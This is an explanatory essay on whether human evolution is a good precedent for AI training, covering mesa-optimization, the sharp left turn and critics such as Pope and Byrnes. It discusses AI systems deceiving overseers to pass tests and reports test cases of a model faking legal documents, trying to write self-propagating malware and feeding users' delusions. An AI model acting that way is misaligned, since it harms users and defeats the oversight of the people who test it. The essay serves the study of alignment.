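# Human evolution and its rivals as precedents for AI training: how much each analogy can show

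## The argument from human evolution and the ideas it relies on

The argument from human evolution is an argument by analogy about artificial intelligence. It takes what happened to one species as a precedent for what may happen when companies train AI systems, and in its barest form it has three steps:

1. Natural selection favoured genes that spread.
2. It produced human beings, who mostly do not aim at spreading their genes. Many of them use contraception.
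3. So training an AI system towards a target need not produce a system that aims at that target.

The argument matters in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems might do serious harm and how to prevent it. Some researchers use it to support a forecast of human extinction. Others think evolution is a poor precedent and prefer to compare AI training with something else. The argument's first two steps are claims about biology, though not everyone accepts the second. The third applies a result about genes and apes to computer programs, so its strength depends on how similar evolution and AI training are.

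### Fitness and the taste for sugar

Natural selection happens wherever things reproduce, offspring inherit their parents' design, designs vary, and some of the variation affects how much its bearers reproduce. Variants that help their own propagation then become commoner, and nobody has to steer. Biologists measure success in this process by inclusive genetic fitness: how well an organism's genes spread, counting copies that pass through relatives as well as through its own offspring. Relatives count because they are likely to carry the same genes. In the rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton derived in 1964, a gene for helping relatives spreads when

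r × b > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. A gene that costs its bearer one child therefore spreads if it brings the bearer's siblings more than two extra children, or the bearer's cousins more than eight.

No organism has to know this for it to be true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used sugar as an example in his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Calories were scarce for our distant ancestors, and those who liked sweet food ate more of it, survived and had children who liked it too. The mechanism that spread is a sensor on the tongue connected to the brain's reinforcement circuitry. It makes a person want more of whatever tasted sweet, but it contains no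 information about genes. Calories are now cheap and often harmful, yet the sensor works as it always did. Yudkowsky remarks that a person deliberately trying to maximise inclusive genetic fitness would never eat a cookie unless starving.

An adaptation is an inherited mechanism that evolved because it helped ancestors reproduce. An organism executes an adaptation when it acts as the mechanism prompts, regardless of the consequences now. It pursues fitness when it works out which action would spread its genes furthest and then takes it. The two produce much the same behaviour in the conditions in which the mechanism evolved. But a calorie-free sweetener appeals to a creature with a sweet tooth and is of no use to a forager pursuing fitness. People who execute adaptations can still plan elaborately for dinner, but their goal is to eat dinner rather than to spread their genes.

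### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. Developers feed the network text and have it assign a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that did come next. If "Paris" follows "The capital of France is" and the network gave it a probability of 0.1, the error is about 2.3. At 0.5, the error would be about 0.7.

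Gradient descent is the method that brings the error down. It calculates, for every parameter at once, how the error would change if that parameter moved a little, and then moves each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

new value = old value − (step size × slope of the error for that parameter)

The procedure repeats over an enormous quantity of text. The resulting model is very good at continuing a document but not yet much use as an assistant, so developers begin a second phase, post-training. They apply the same method to examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers. They also have the model produce its own answers, which are then scored by people, by a second network that has learned to predict people's judgements, or by an automatic check, such as whether code runs. The score is the reward, the signal that strengthens the behaviour that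 preceded it. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* shows the resemblance between AI training and evolution most clearly, though it goes on to argue against the analogy. When a programmer trains a network to play Pac-Man, an inner algorithm takes in the screen and chooses moves, while an outer algorithm, probably gradient descent, edits the inner one so that it plays better. In humans, the inner algorithm runs in the brain and the outer one is natural selection. Both outer algorithms change the inner one based on its results, and neither guarantees that it will contain a goal matching the standard that shaped it. Goal divergence occurs when an agent pursues something other than what the process selected or rewarded.

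### From evolutionary psychology to a forecast about AI

The distinction between executing adaptations and pursuing fitness comes from a debate among researchers of animal and human behaviour that did not involve AI. During the 1980s, many of them explained behaviour by showing how it maximised fitness in present conditions. The primatologist Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the different social systems within a species all follow from a single underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides replied that this approach gets the causes wrong. They argued that an organism's genes are fixed at conception, so present conditions cannot explain its design. When behaviour still serves fitness, it does so because the present resembles the past in the respects that mattered.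 They thought people make this mistake because feedback in evolution looks a little like goal-seeking in a mind, and people, who reason easily about purposes, confuse the "goal" of evolution with the goal of the organism. Tooby and Cosmides accepted that some psychological mechanisms do seek goals, but they objected to assuming that the goal is fitness.

Yudkowsky's essay borrowed Tooby and Cosmides's phrase about adaptation-executers and illustrated it with a screwdriver. A Phillips screwdriver will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, because its purpose existed only in the designer's mind.

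*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into a framework for machine learning. It reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on some criterion it represents. Humans are optimizers in this sense. A bottle cap is not, because it keeps water in without searching, and neither is a plant, which relies on heuristics supplied by natural selection. Evolution is a "base optimizer" that happened to produce further optimizers, human brains, with criteria of their own. Gradient descent might also produce optimizers, and the paper calls a trained system that is one a "mesa-optimizer".

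In their toy example, an agent learns to solve mazes in which every door is red, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour either. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the first agent would go to the doors and the second to the red objects. Red is a proxy for doors in the training mazes, roughly as sweetness was once a proxy for calories.

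Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the gap between what programmers intend and what they reward from the gap between what they reward and what the system pursues. Human evolution illustrates only the second, since natural selection had no programmer with intentions. In a footnote, they call the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and say that they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

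Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made human evolution the "central analogy" of *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), an essay about what happens when an AI system becomes competent far outside the situations it trained in. Ancestral apes could not reason about genes; they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Humans can reason about genes, but that is still not why they eat or have sex, and they invented condoms. Soares expects that an AI's skills will likewise carry over to new domains but its good behaviour will not. He argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons in accurate and useful thinking, so training pushes systems towards general competence, but nothing comparable pushes their objectives towards the ones the developers had in mind. He calls the moment when competence takes off a "sharp left turn". *Does human evolution imply a sharp left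 turn from AIs?* disputes the analogy, arguing that the take-off in human competence had causes peculiar to evolution.

The strongest version of the argument is in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' summary (2025), they reason that developers cannot directly give a model a desire to help people and can only reward outward signs of it, such as users' approval. A system with more power than it had in training might then find that it can get approval by drugging people, or it might have acquired a stranger preference, as far from human welfare as sucralose is from sugar. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers will almost certainly fail to instil drives that stay compatible with human well-being outside training.

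A reader may object that evolution also produced kindness. The book's online supplement, *Human Values Are Contingent*, answers with what it presents as a decent guess. Early primates needed to predict one another, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as a model of somebody else's. Imagining what another felt made them feel some of it themselves, which is why people wince when a stranger drops a rock on a toe. A language model does not start with a humanlike brain to use this way, so on this account gradient descent cannot take the shortcut that led to sympathy. That may be right, but the argument relies on a difference between evolution and training, and anyone who uses it has to let critics point to differences as well.

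### Three questions

Between 1990 and 2025, the argument changed from a point about how to explain behaviour to a claim about what can happen in training, and then to a claim about what almost certainly will happen. These three positions need different evidence, so it helps to ask separately whether goals can diverge, how often they will, and at what stage.

For the first, a single case may be enough. If a process that shapes agents by their results has even once produced agents with other aims, then this is possible. The red doors thought experiment shows the same thing by logic alone. Humans add a real example, in agents clever enough to build computers.

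Human evolution is a single case, so it cannot show how often the same outcome would occur. To conclude that it will almost certainly happen with AI, Yudkowsky and Soares must also assume that only a tiny fraction of the drives training could produce are compatible with human flourishing, and that developers who cannot read a model's parameters will not find and fix the fault in time. Those premises may be true, but evolution does not establish them.

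The stage at which divergence appears matters most to anyone who has to decide whether a model is safe to release. Developers can see divergence and retrain if it appears while systems are weak, but if it appears only once they are strong, good behavior in testing offers little reassurance. Soares says that improving scores on such tests will create a false sense of security. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that divergence comes late, in a passage that *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* quotes and disputes. By his reckoning, humans had not diverged from reproductive fitness even when farming arrived, some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. Whether and when humans diverged from it is disputed.

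"Stage" can also mean either when a mismatch forms or when it begins to show. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described a small mismatch between what our ancestors pursued and what was good for them, which grew large when technology brought fast food and Oreos. In his account, the mismatch existed all along, because people already had the taste for sugar before technology gave them new ways to satisfy it. A developer would want to know both times, and the second may be much later than the first.

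All these answers assume that AI training is enough like evolution for one to inform the other. Defenders of the comparison point out that natural selection is the only process other than AI development that has produced general intelligence. The comparison with evolution has four main rivals. Within-lifetime learning, the changes that experience makes in one person's or animal's brain, looks closer to gradient descent because it adjusts a single mind directly, whereas evolution depends on chance mutations. In selective breeding, a breeder chooses which animals reproduce based on the traits they have. Maarten Boudry prefers this model in the talk *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, and *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* works it out at length. The case for it is that developers also choose what to reward. Cultural evolution, the change in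 ideas, skills and norms as people copy, alter and keep or drop them, is relevant because language models learn from what people have written. Corporations provide long experience of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you cannot fully observe or specify what they do.

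## The case for evolution as the closest precedent

Yudkowsky and Soares put evolution ahead of its rivals because it started without any minds and produced a species that does physics. No other known process has done this, unless AI development now counts. Breeders start with animals that already have brains, and parents start with children who are already built to learn. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the pessimist makes the usual form of the argument, that human evolution is "our only example of an outer optimization loop producing an inner general intelligence". The pessimist grants that evolution and gradient descent differ, but thinks the differences do not affect the lesson.

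Natural selection and gradient descent also work in a similar way. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe both as optimisers that "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". Natural selection did not distinguish a liking for sweetness from a wish for descendants. Gradient descent changes a parameter because the change reduces the error, whether that parameter helps to store a fact, a habit of speech or something like a desire, and the developers need not know which. Another part of the supplement, *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, points out that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it. If so, an optimiser can produce a capable mind without anyone having chosen its goals.

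Children complicate the claim that there is only one case, since almost all of them develop general intelligence. Defenders can reply that evolution has already shaped much of a child's brain by birth. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* supports them by comparing training to evolution, and learning within a lifetime to what a finished model does with the text in front of it. Pre-training takes several orders of magnitude more text than any person reads in a lifetime, and teaching a finished model a new skill by gradient descent takes a large dataset. But people can learn from a handful of examples, and so can a model when a user puts the examples in its prompt.

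Buckman also notes a weakness in this pairing. Language models have more parameters than the human genome has letters, and they start a session far more capable than a newborn, so training may put into the parameters much that humans learn only in childhood. Quintin Pope starts from the same difference in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* when he objects that evolution shaped how brains learn rather than what they learn.

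### Selection as a gradient method

Part of the resemblance is mathematical. Take a trait z, such as leg length, and let w be an animal's number of offspring relative to the population's average. If offspring resemble their parents on average, one generation of selection changes the mean of the trait by its covariance with fitness:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z)

Average leg length therefore rises if long-legged animals leave more offspring than short-legged ones. Now suppose that fitness rises with leg length in roughly a straight line across the lengths found in the population. The covariance then equals the variance of the trait times the slope of that line:

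change in mean z = Var(z) × slope of fitness

If an extra centimetre of leg brings 5% more offspring and the variance is 4 square centimetres, average leg length grows by 0.2 centimetres in a generation. The update rule of gradient descent has the same form, except that it uses a step size instead of the variance and reduces an error instead of increasing fitness.

The biologist Russell Lande published the version for many traits in the 1970s:

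Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Here Δz̄ is the change in the average traits, W̄ is mean fitness, ∇ is its slope with respect to each trait, and G is a table of how much each trait varies and how much the traits vary together. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) derives the equation from the two assumptions above, faithful inheritance and a straight-line approximation. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) calls it "literally gradient ascent".

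Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a similar result for neural networks. They studied training by random mutation, which makes small random changes to a network and keeps or rejects each one according to its effect on the error. Changes that reduce the error survive more often than those that increase it, and the parts of the changes that have almost no effect on the error cancel out. In the limit of very small mutations, this is equivalent to gradient descent plus random noise, and the average over many independent runs follows gradient descent. Simulations showed the match for larger mutations too, in both shallow and deep networks.

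Evolution would match AI training exactly only if mutations were tiny and equally likely in every direction, and if the standard of fitness stayed fixed. Real evolution doesn't meet these conditions. Genes come in discrete letters, sex reshuffles them, and an animal's fitness depends on its rivals, prey and parasites, which are also evolving. This changing standard of fitness makes evolution look more like training in which an AI system plays against copies of itself.

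The equivalence supports one premise of the argument. In both processes the slope depends only on results, so two inner mechanisms with the same results get the same push, even if they would behave differently in other conditions. But the mathematics is too general to make evolution a closer precedent than its rivals. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank fits natural selection and gradient descent into a single formula that also covers Bayesian updating (revising beliefs in light of evidence) and most other learning algorithms. Frank presents the formula as a mathematical structure rather than an empirical hypothesis.

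The formula also shows that a population cannot evolve in a direction in which it has no heritable variation, however strongly selection favors it, whereas plain gradient descent can change every parameter. The equations leave out another difference, which is that selection changes genes that build brains that then learn, while gradient descent directly changes the network that acts.

### Why divergence would appear late

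Yudkowsky and Soares expect a wrong goal to stay hidden while an agent is weak. Before contraception, an ancestor who wanted sex would have behaved much like one who wanted descendants. Similarly, a model that wants approval will act like one that wants to help people until it has enough power to get approval by other means.

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism, argues that developers cannot train this problem away by letting the system act, scoring the result and adjusting, because some actions would kill the people scoring them. Developers must instead train the system in conditions where bad goals would be harmless, and hope that good behaviour carries over to conditions where they would be dangerous. A more intelligent system has new ways to act and think, and Yudkowsky warns that these may create new problems or bring back ones that an early patch seemed to fix.

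Deception is the main example, because a system that understands its situation could behave well in order to get through testing. Yudkowsky guesses that about half the problems of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would naturally first appear after systems had started to deceive. He says he is guessing from ignorance, so the estimate should carry little weight. He also considers bringing on the later problems early, in the laboratory, as a remedy. This helps only if researchers foresee the problems, reproduce them in the right form and find fixes that still work on stronger systems.

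Contraception is a good example from human history of a new option exposing an old desire, but nothing in evolution corresponds to an AI system deceiving its overseer. Our ancestors had no overseer to fool, and they looked fit because they were fit. Anyone who expects AI systems to hide their goals needs evidence from AI, or an argument about what a capable planner would do.

The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* suggests that aliens who studied early humans could have predicted that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than gene frequencies. The pessimist agrees that sane aliens could, but replies that they could also predict what today's language models will come to care about, which has no name in English. Neither can prove the point, but the exchange shows that divergence can be invisible in behaviour and still be visible in the mechanism, as the sensor for sweetness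 was on the human tongue. The late-divergence prediction is therefore a stronger objection to tests of behaviour than to methods for reading a model's internals, and its scope depends on how good those methods become.

### Good behaviour in weaker systems

Yudkowsky and Soares apply this reasoning to the models of 2025 in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They say that prehistoric humans passed on their genes well, yet humans later invented birth control. Suppose that a model that really wants to help would behave well in 99 out of 100 ordinary conversations, and that a model with odder drives, trained to look helpful, would do the same. Good behaviour in such a conversation would then give no reason to think the model is one kind rather than the other. A model's statement that it is friendly is worth even less, because developers trained it until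 it said so.

Yudkowsky and Soares look at strange and high-pressure situations. In tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 faked legal documents and tried to write self-propagating malware. Chatbots have fed users' delusions, even though the same models will call this harmful when asked. Yudkowsky and Soares take the chatbot case as early evidence that a model can know what friendliness requires and not act on it.

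These cases fit a theory of strange drives. They fit less well with the prediction that divergence stays hidden until systems are strong, because people found them in systems that were still fairly weak. Anthropic also said that the released version of Opus 4 behaved roughly like other deployed models. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that some problems come early and others late, and that fixing the early ones is little evidence about the late ones. That may be so, but if bad conduct in an unusual test supports the theory of strange drives, good conduct in the same test must count against it, at least a little.

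Soares admitted in 2022 that people who doubt the theory are liable to go on doubting it until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence he expects is already available. The theory may still be true, but its supporters would be slow to find out if it were false.

Testing may also get harder as models improve. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, argues that smarter systems are harder to fool, and that training one to behave well when it knows it is in a test is not much better than training it to say it would never kill anyone. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them.)

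### The genome bottleneck

The largest difference that Yudkowsky and Soares concede is in how much information evolution and gradient descent can each store. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, and much of that is repetitive junk. Yudkowsky has guessed that the part that specifies the brain's wiring is closer to 7.5 megabytes. The 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, roughly a thousand times the size of the genome. Gradient descent is also faster. Selection could add only a few bits per generation to our ancestors' genes, while gradient descent calculates how to adjust every parameter with each batch of text. According to *Deep Differences*, gradient descent learns more from a thousand batches than selection adds to genes in a thousand generations.

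Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes humanlike kindness less likely in AI. Genes had no room for full instructions about when to be loyal and when to cheat, but a few genes could build a creature that really cared about its friends and so looked like a good friend without further instructions. Our ancestors also needed to look honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so a model can learn what a kind person would say in each situation without acquiring the motive, just as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent still favours simple solutions, but they think it does so much less than natural selection.

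Critics find the same difference reassuring. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* points out that selection depended only on which genes spread. It never corrected how an ancestor handled a quarrel or chose a meal, so human drives depended on accidents of the ancestral environment. Developers can supply as much correction as they like, and a model that has to match billions of examples is far less able to rely on odd shortcuts. On this view, the simplest function that predicts text does only that and has no hidden aim.

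The pessimist answers that developers then apply reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The optimist thinks a little reinforcement learning is safe when most of the model's abilities come from imitating people, but this reply gets weaker as developers use more of it. Harms notes that training on human feedback now uses a small part of the computing power, and that most goes to pre-training, feedback from other AI systems and rewards that a program can check.

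More correction constrains behaviour, but it constrains goals only if the examples vary in the right ways. A million mazes in which every door is red would train an agent to navigate very precisely, but would leave open whether it seeks doors or red things. A few mazes with blue doors would do more to settle this. The critics are right that developers can add such mazes and natural selection could not, but developers need to know which mazes to add.

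The argument about kindness also has a gap, because a narrow bottleneck is evidently not enough to produce kindness. Lions have small genomes too, and *Deep Differences* mentions that they routinely kill one another's cubs. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that rerunning evolution from the jellyfish onwards would almost certainly not give the same result. At most, the bottleneck explains why selection tends to build general motives instead of long lists of responses. But if gradient descent builds more such lists, it may also be less likely to produce an agent that pursues a single alien goal. The supplement offers a "wild guess" that Llama 3.1 was mostly a huge collection of shallow memorised patterns, though by August 2025 its authors thought newer models were somewhat less shallow. A system like that would lack much of a human's ambition as well as a human's kindness.

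### Complications that resist repair

Several critics reply that AI developers, unlike natural selection, can observe and direct what they produce. In a 2025 response to the book, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that developers are trying to do the equivalent of producing creatures that maximise their fitness in unfamiliar environments, which evolution never aimed to do. They can watch a model in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it fail, and look inside it with tools that partly reveal how it works. They can also shape individual minds in detail and train away any general desire for power. Paul Christiano appeals to the same kind of control when he suggests that breeding animals for friendliness would be a better analogy.

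Defenders of the book answered that this misreads the purpose of the evolution analogy. They read it as supporting only the first step of a longer argument, which is that within a single training run, the link between the training environment and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. In their view, that is enough to show that alignment is not a job for fools. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write that if all the complications were visible early and had easy solutions, their warning would be about what happens "if any fool builds it".

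The stronger conclusion also requires that some complications are hard to spot and some are hard to repair. On MacAskill's list, varied tests and tools for looking inside a model are ways to spot complications, and detailed shaping and training against ambition are ways to repair them. The defenders reply that current models still behave in ways their developers did not intend, so today's methods do not work well enough. They add that the worst complications may not exist yet when developers look. Some might appear only after a system has done a great deal of thinking and learning, others after it has reflected on and corrected its own goals, and others only in new AI systems that it builds.

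Human history offers a partial example of the second kind. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and gave them equal standing, played a large part in ending most slavery. Even with a full description of a savannah ape's brain, someone trying to predict modern human values would also have had to predict how those later arguments would go.

This defence is more careful than the bare analogy, and it relies much less on evolution. It depends mostly on the claims about detection and repair. The chapter that presents the analogy supports the claim about detection with a few examples and gives no support for the claim about repair. Critics also doubt that the book distinguished so sharply between a single training run and the whole process in which people inspect the results and adjust. If it did not, the differences MacAskill points out count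 against the analogy after all. In any case, a working alignment method would presumably exploit some difference between training and evolution, so human evolution alone cannot show that a given method will fail.

Harms, who defends the analogy against the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, grants his main point that AI training differs importantly from evolution because an intelligent designer can check, anticipate and adapt. Harms sees some hope in this, but he doubts that the companies are using the advantage or that foresight will be enough. He gives the example of a human mind that is copied into a computer and then edits itself until it wants only to make money as an accountant. A powerful AI might have to decide how to treat such a being, and Harms estimates that approximately none of any language model's training bears on that question, just as none of our ancestors were selected for how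 they would respond to condoms. Developers can add this case to training now that someone has thought of it, but they cannot do the same for technologies that nobody has imagined.

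## Within-lifetime human learning as the closer comparison

Natural selection could change what people want only indirectly, by changing their genes. Genes build brains that learn, and each brain acquires its tastes and loyalties through experience. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Quintin Pope argues that this last step is the one that resembles AI training. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people can.) On this view, to predict how an AI system's values will relate to what its developers rewarded, we should look at how people's values relate to what they have found rewarding.

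### Genes, reward circuits and values

Pope argues that a person's values depend on how their brain learns, which events its reward circuitry responds to, and what happens in their life. Evolution influences those values only by shaping the learning process and the circuitry. Someone who fully knew the learning process, the circuitry and the person's life could therefore predict the values without knowing anything about evolution.

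Gradient descent is closer to within-lifetime learning than to evolution because it directly changes the network that will act. Evolution changes brains only indirectly, through the genome, and very slowly. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates for every step that evolution takes. When the brain dies, everything it learned is lost except what culture passes on, and Pope thinks this cultural transmission explains the sudden rise in human abilities. AI developers don't train a model for a billion steps, delete it and then make one small change to the training code. Pope thinks the genome's small size is another relevant difference, because a system's size strongly affects how it learns.

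*The evolution argument sucks* (2026) similarly argues that evolution produces a type of organism, while a training run produces one particular network. To succeed, a genome would have to make people want genetic fitness whatever happened to them as they grew up. A developer in the same position could choose only a network's architecture and training settings, and nobody tries to build a safe AI that way.

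Pope also argues that evolution had next to no chance of producing people who valued genetic fitness. No ancestor had the concept, so none was more inclined than another to care about it, and selection had no variation to act on. Hubinger and colleagues had similarly noted that early humans could not learn about DNA from their senses, so a brain that aimed at fitness would have needed an innate model of it. A language model is better placed because people often write about honesty and kindness, and the model learns those concepts in training. But having a concept only makes it possible to value the thing. Biologists have understood inclusive genetic fitness since 1964, yet few of them seem to have made it their main goal.

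Human learning is also easier to observe than human evolution. Humans evolved once, in conditions that researchers have to reconstruct, but billions of people are learning now, with somewhat different brains and very different upbringings, and researchers can watch them and run experiments. These people are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they share nearly all their genes and presumably most of their reward circuitry, which makes them many trials of roughly one design. Pope accepts that humans are a tiny sample of possible minds, but he thinks evolution is an even narrower sample of the ways to shape one. In 2022 he put about 60% of the weight on human learning, 4% on evolution and 36% on everything else, including economics and results from machine learning. He had not thought deeply about the figures, and he later shifted a good deal of the weight to machine learning.

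All this assumes that learning accounts for most of what adults want. *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023) asks why people compare the two processes at all. In reply, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, but pointed out that another school of thought, including Steven Pinker as well as Tooby and Cosmides, gives lifetime learning a smaller role. He places Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to that school and traces some of the disagreement about AI to this difference. If genes specify many adult motives in detail, Pope's two stages are harder to separate and evolution regains some of its relevance.

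### Two training runs

Every modern person started with a new brain and trained it in the modern world. Pope therefore rejects the common description of humans in the evolution analogy as agents that trained on the savannah and now operate in a world of condoms and ice cream. Modern humans and their ancestors are more like two networks trained with the same code on different data. Two such networks usually differ more than a single network changes when it moves from one setting to another. If Pope is right, the history of our species makes trained systems look less stable than they are.

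When a girl tastes ice cream for the first time, her reward circuitry responds and she wants more. Her learning has worked normally, since she has come to like something that rewarded her. Pope concludes that developers should not reward AI systems for bad actions. He admits that this is not easy, particularly when the reward comes from a second network whose exact standards nobody knows. He also makes the stronger claim that a failure with causes peculiar to evolution is no evidence about AI.

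The claim about separate training runs is correct as a description of human history, so the taste for ice cream cannot show what happens when an agent with settled goals meets new conditions. However, the same reward circuitry operated in both the ancestral and modern environments, and in the modern one it rewarded things that no longer served fitness. Developers risk the same kind of failure when they carry a scoring method over from one model to the next, or from simple tasks to complicated ones.

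Lifetime learning also offers no clear example of what Pope says evolution lacks. A company normally stops adjusting a model's parameters before customers use it, but people never stop learning, so no human life has a point at which training ends and use begins. The nearest human equivalent to using a trained model is an adult's first response to something new, before the adult has learned from it.

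### Two ways to match people with models

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes proposed the mapping that Pope relies on, in which the human genome corresponds to the training code. Others match the same parts differently.

| In humans | If training is like a lifetime | If training is like evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Engineers who design the training | Gradient descent |
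| Genome | Training code, including the reward | The network's parameters |
| Learning in one lifetime | Gradient descent | What the model picks up from its prompt |
| An adult's learned brain connections | The trained parameters | The model's temporary state during a session |

The lifetime mapping has the advantage that a brain's connections and a network's parameters both store what the system has learned. The genome cannot do this, because DNA has no room to describe every connection, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). Patel concludes that evolution found the learning algorithm, which is the role engineers have in AI. Byrnes observes that people invented and wrote every well-known learning algorithm, and used automatic search only to tune a few settings. Post-training also fits this mapping, since a separate scorer supplies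 the reward, somewhat as circuits deep in the brain do for the cortex.

The case for the evolution mapping starts from Buckman's point that a model resembles a quick human learner only when it works from its prompt. Karpathy, an AI researcher and Patel's guest, calls pre-training "crappy evolution" because it brings a system to a useful starting point with a lot already built in. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, without having learned to by trial and error. Patel objected that evolution provides a way of finding knowledge, whereas pre-training provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pre-training does both, because as the network absorbs facts it also develops general procedures, including the ability to learn from a prompt.

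Patel compared how much information a model stores per token (a word or word fragment) from training and from its prompt. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its parameters hold roughly 0.07 bits per token. When the model reads a prompt, its temporary memory grows by about 320 kilobytes per token, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares information in the parameters to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and information in the prompt to working memory. His comparison weakens the evolution mapping, because working memory is a small part of what a person acquires in a lifetime. But it fits the lifetime mapping quite well, with the parameters as long-term memory.

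For questions about goals, the lifetime mapping fits today's models better than the evolution mapping does. Gradient descent directly changes the network whose goals are in doubt, and developers can reward or correct particular things it does. The evolution mapping would fit better if systems did more of their learning after training. An agent that works alone for weeks and builds on its own notes could develop aims too late for gradient descent to correct them. Charlie Steiner, who also answered CuriousApe11's question, wrote that evolution may be the better analogy for future systems that do a lot of learning how to learn. Steiner added that neither comparison helps much with a system that deliberately redesigns itself.

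### A child who learns to share

Alex Turner, whom Pope quotes, suggests that reward turns into values by strengthening the thoughts that led to it, or at least those that the brain's learning process identifies as having led to it. A thought that never comes before a reward cannot be strengthened this way.

Suppose a four-year-old gives half her biscuit to her brother. He grins, their father praises her, and her reward circuitry responds. On Turner's account, the reward strengthens whatever was in her mind as she broke the biscuit. Thinking about her brother's face would make her a little more inclined to please him, while thinking that her father was watching would make her more inclined to share in front of her father. She was not thinking about dopamine or the genes she shares with her brother, so she doesn't come to care about either, though Hamilton's rule may still partly explain why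 pleasing a brother feels good. After a few hundred such episodes, she may value her brother's happiness, her father's good opinion, or both. Her behaviour at the table would not show which, because her father is there. Whether she still shares when he is out of the room would be better evidence.

If AI systems learn as she does, their values will start to form early, around whatever concepts they have when the rewards arrive. Turner gives people and lollipops as examples of concepts that a learner acquires early, just by getting better at predicting what happens next. The values will also have a lot in common with the experiences that training rewarded. Pope says that someone who grew up loving dogs probably does not want a future without dogs, or one in which they suffer. He doubts that great power would change this, though he accepts that many people would harm themselves by reckless self-modification.

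The acquired values will usually not include reward itself. Pope imagines a button that would stimulate a person's reward circuitry as strongly as possible but also kill a beloved relative. Most people would not press it, because they care about the relative and have never cared about reward as such. Pope counts this as goal divergence. In a new environment, people predictably get less reward than they could because they keep values they acquired in the old one. Reward here takes the place of genetic fitness in Yudkowsky's argument.

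On this analogy, then, a gap between reward and values appears in childhood, and greater ability does not by itself make the values stranger. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system's real aims to become visible only once it is powerful, whereas Pope expects a powerful system to want much the same things as it did when it was weak. The support for Pope's view is mostly intuition about how people would behave. Addictive drugs are the closest real-life equivalent of his button, and the evidence from them is mixed. Many people avoid them because they foresee what the reward would do to them, but others give up their families for the drugs.

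*Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* goes as far as treating human values as the product of a gap between what a process selected and what the resulting mind pursued. People are mostly glad that they do not live for reward, but that does not show that such gaps are harmless. Running the process again under similar pressures could produce other sets of values that do equally well in training and are terrible by human standards.

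### A designer who chooses the rewards

Pope says that human learning does not show that alignment is easy. Byrnes also prefers the analogy to human learning, but he is much more pessimistic. In 2021 he had no idea whether AI developed through a process like human lifetime learning would be safer than AI developed through a process like evolution, and he expected very difficult problems with goals in either case.

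Evolution's failures are usually excused on the grounds that it could not look ahead, so Byrnes has a thought experiment that replaces it with an intelligent designer called Ev. Ev creates human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. Ev gives them a powerful learning algorithm and then chooses their innate drives, each for a sensible reason. People feel pain when injured, so that they will avoid injury, and they enjoy sweet food, especially when hungry. Ev tests the design on the savannah, adjusts it until people do well there, and then leaves them alone.

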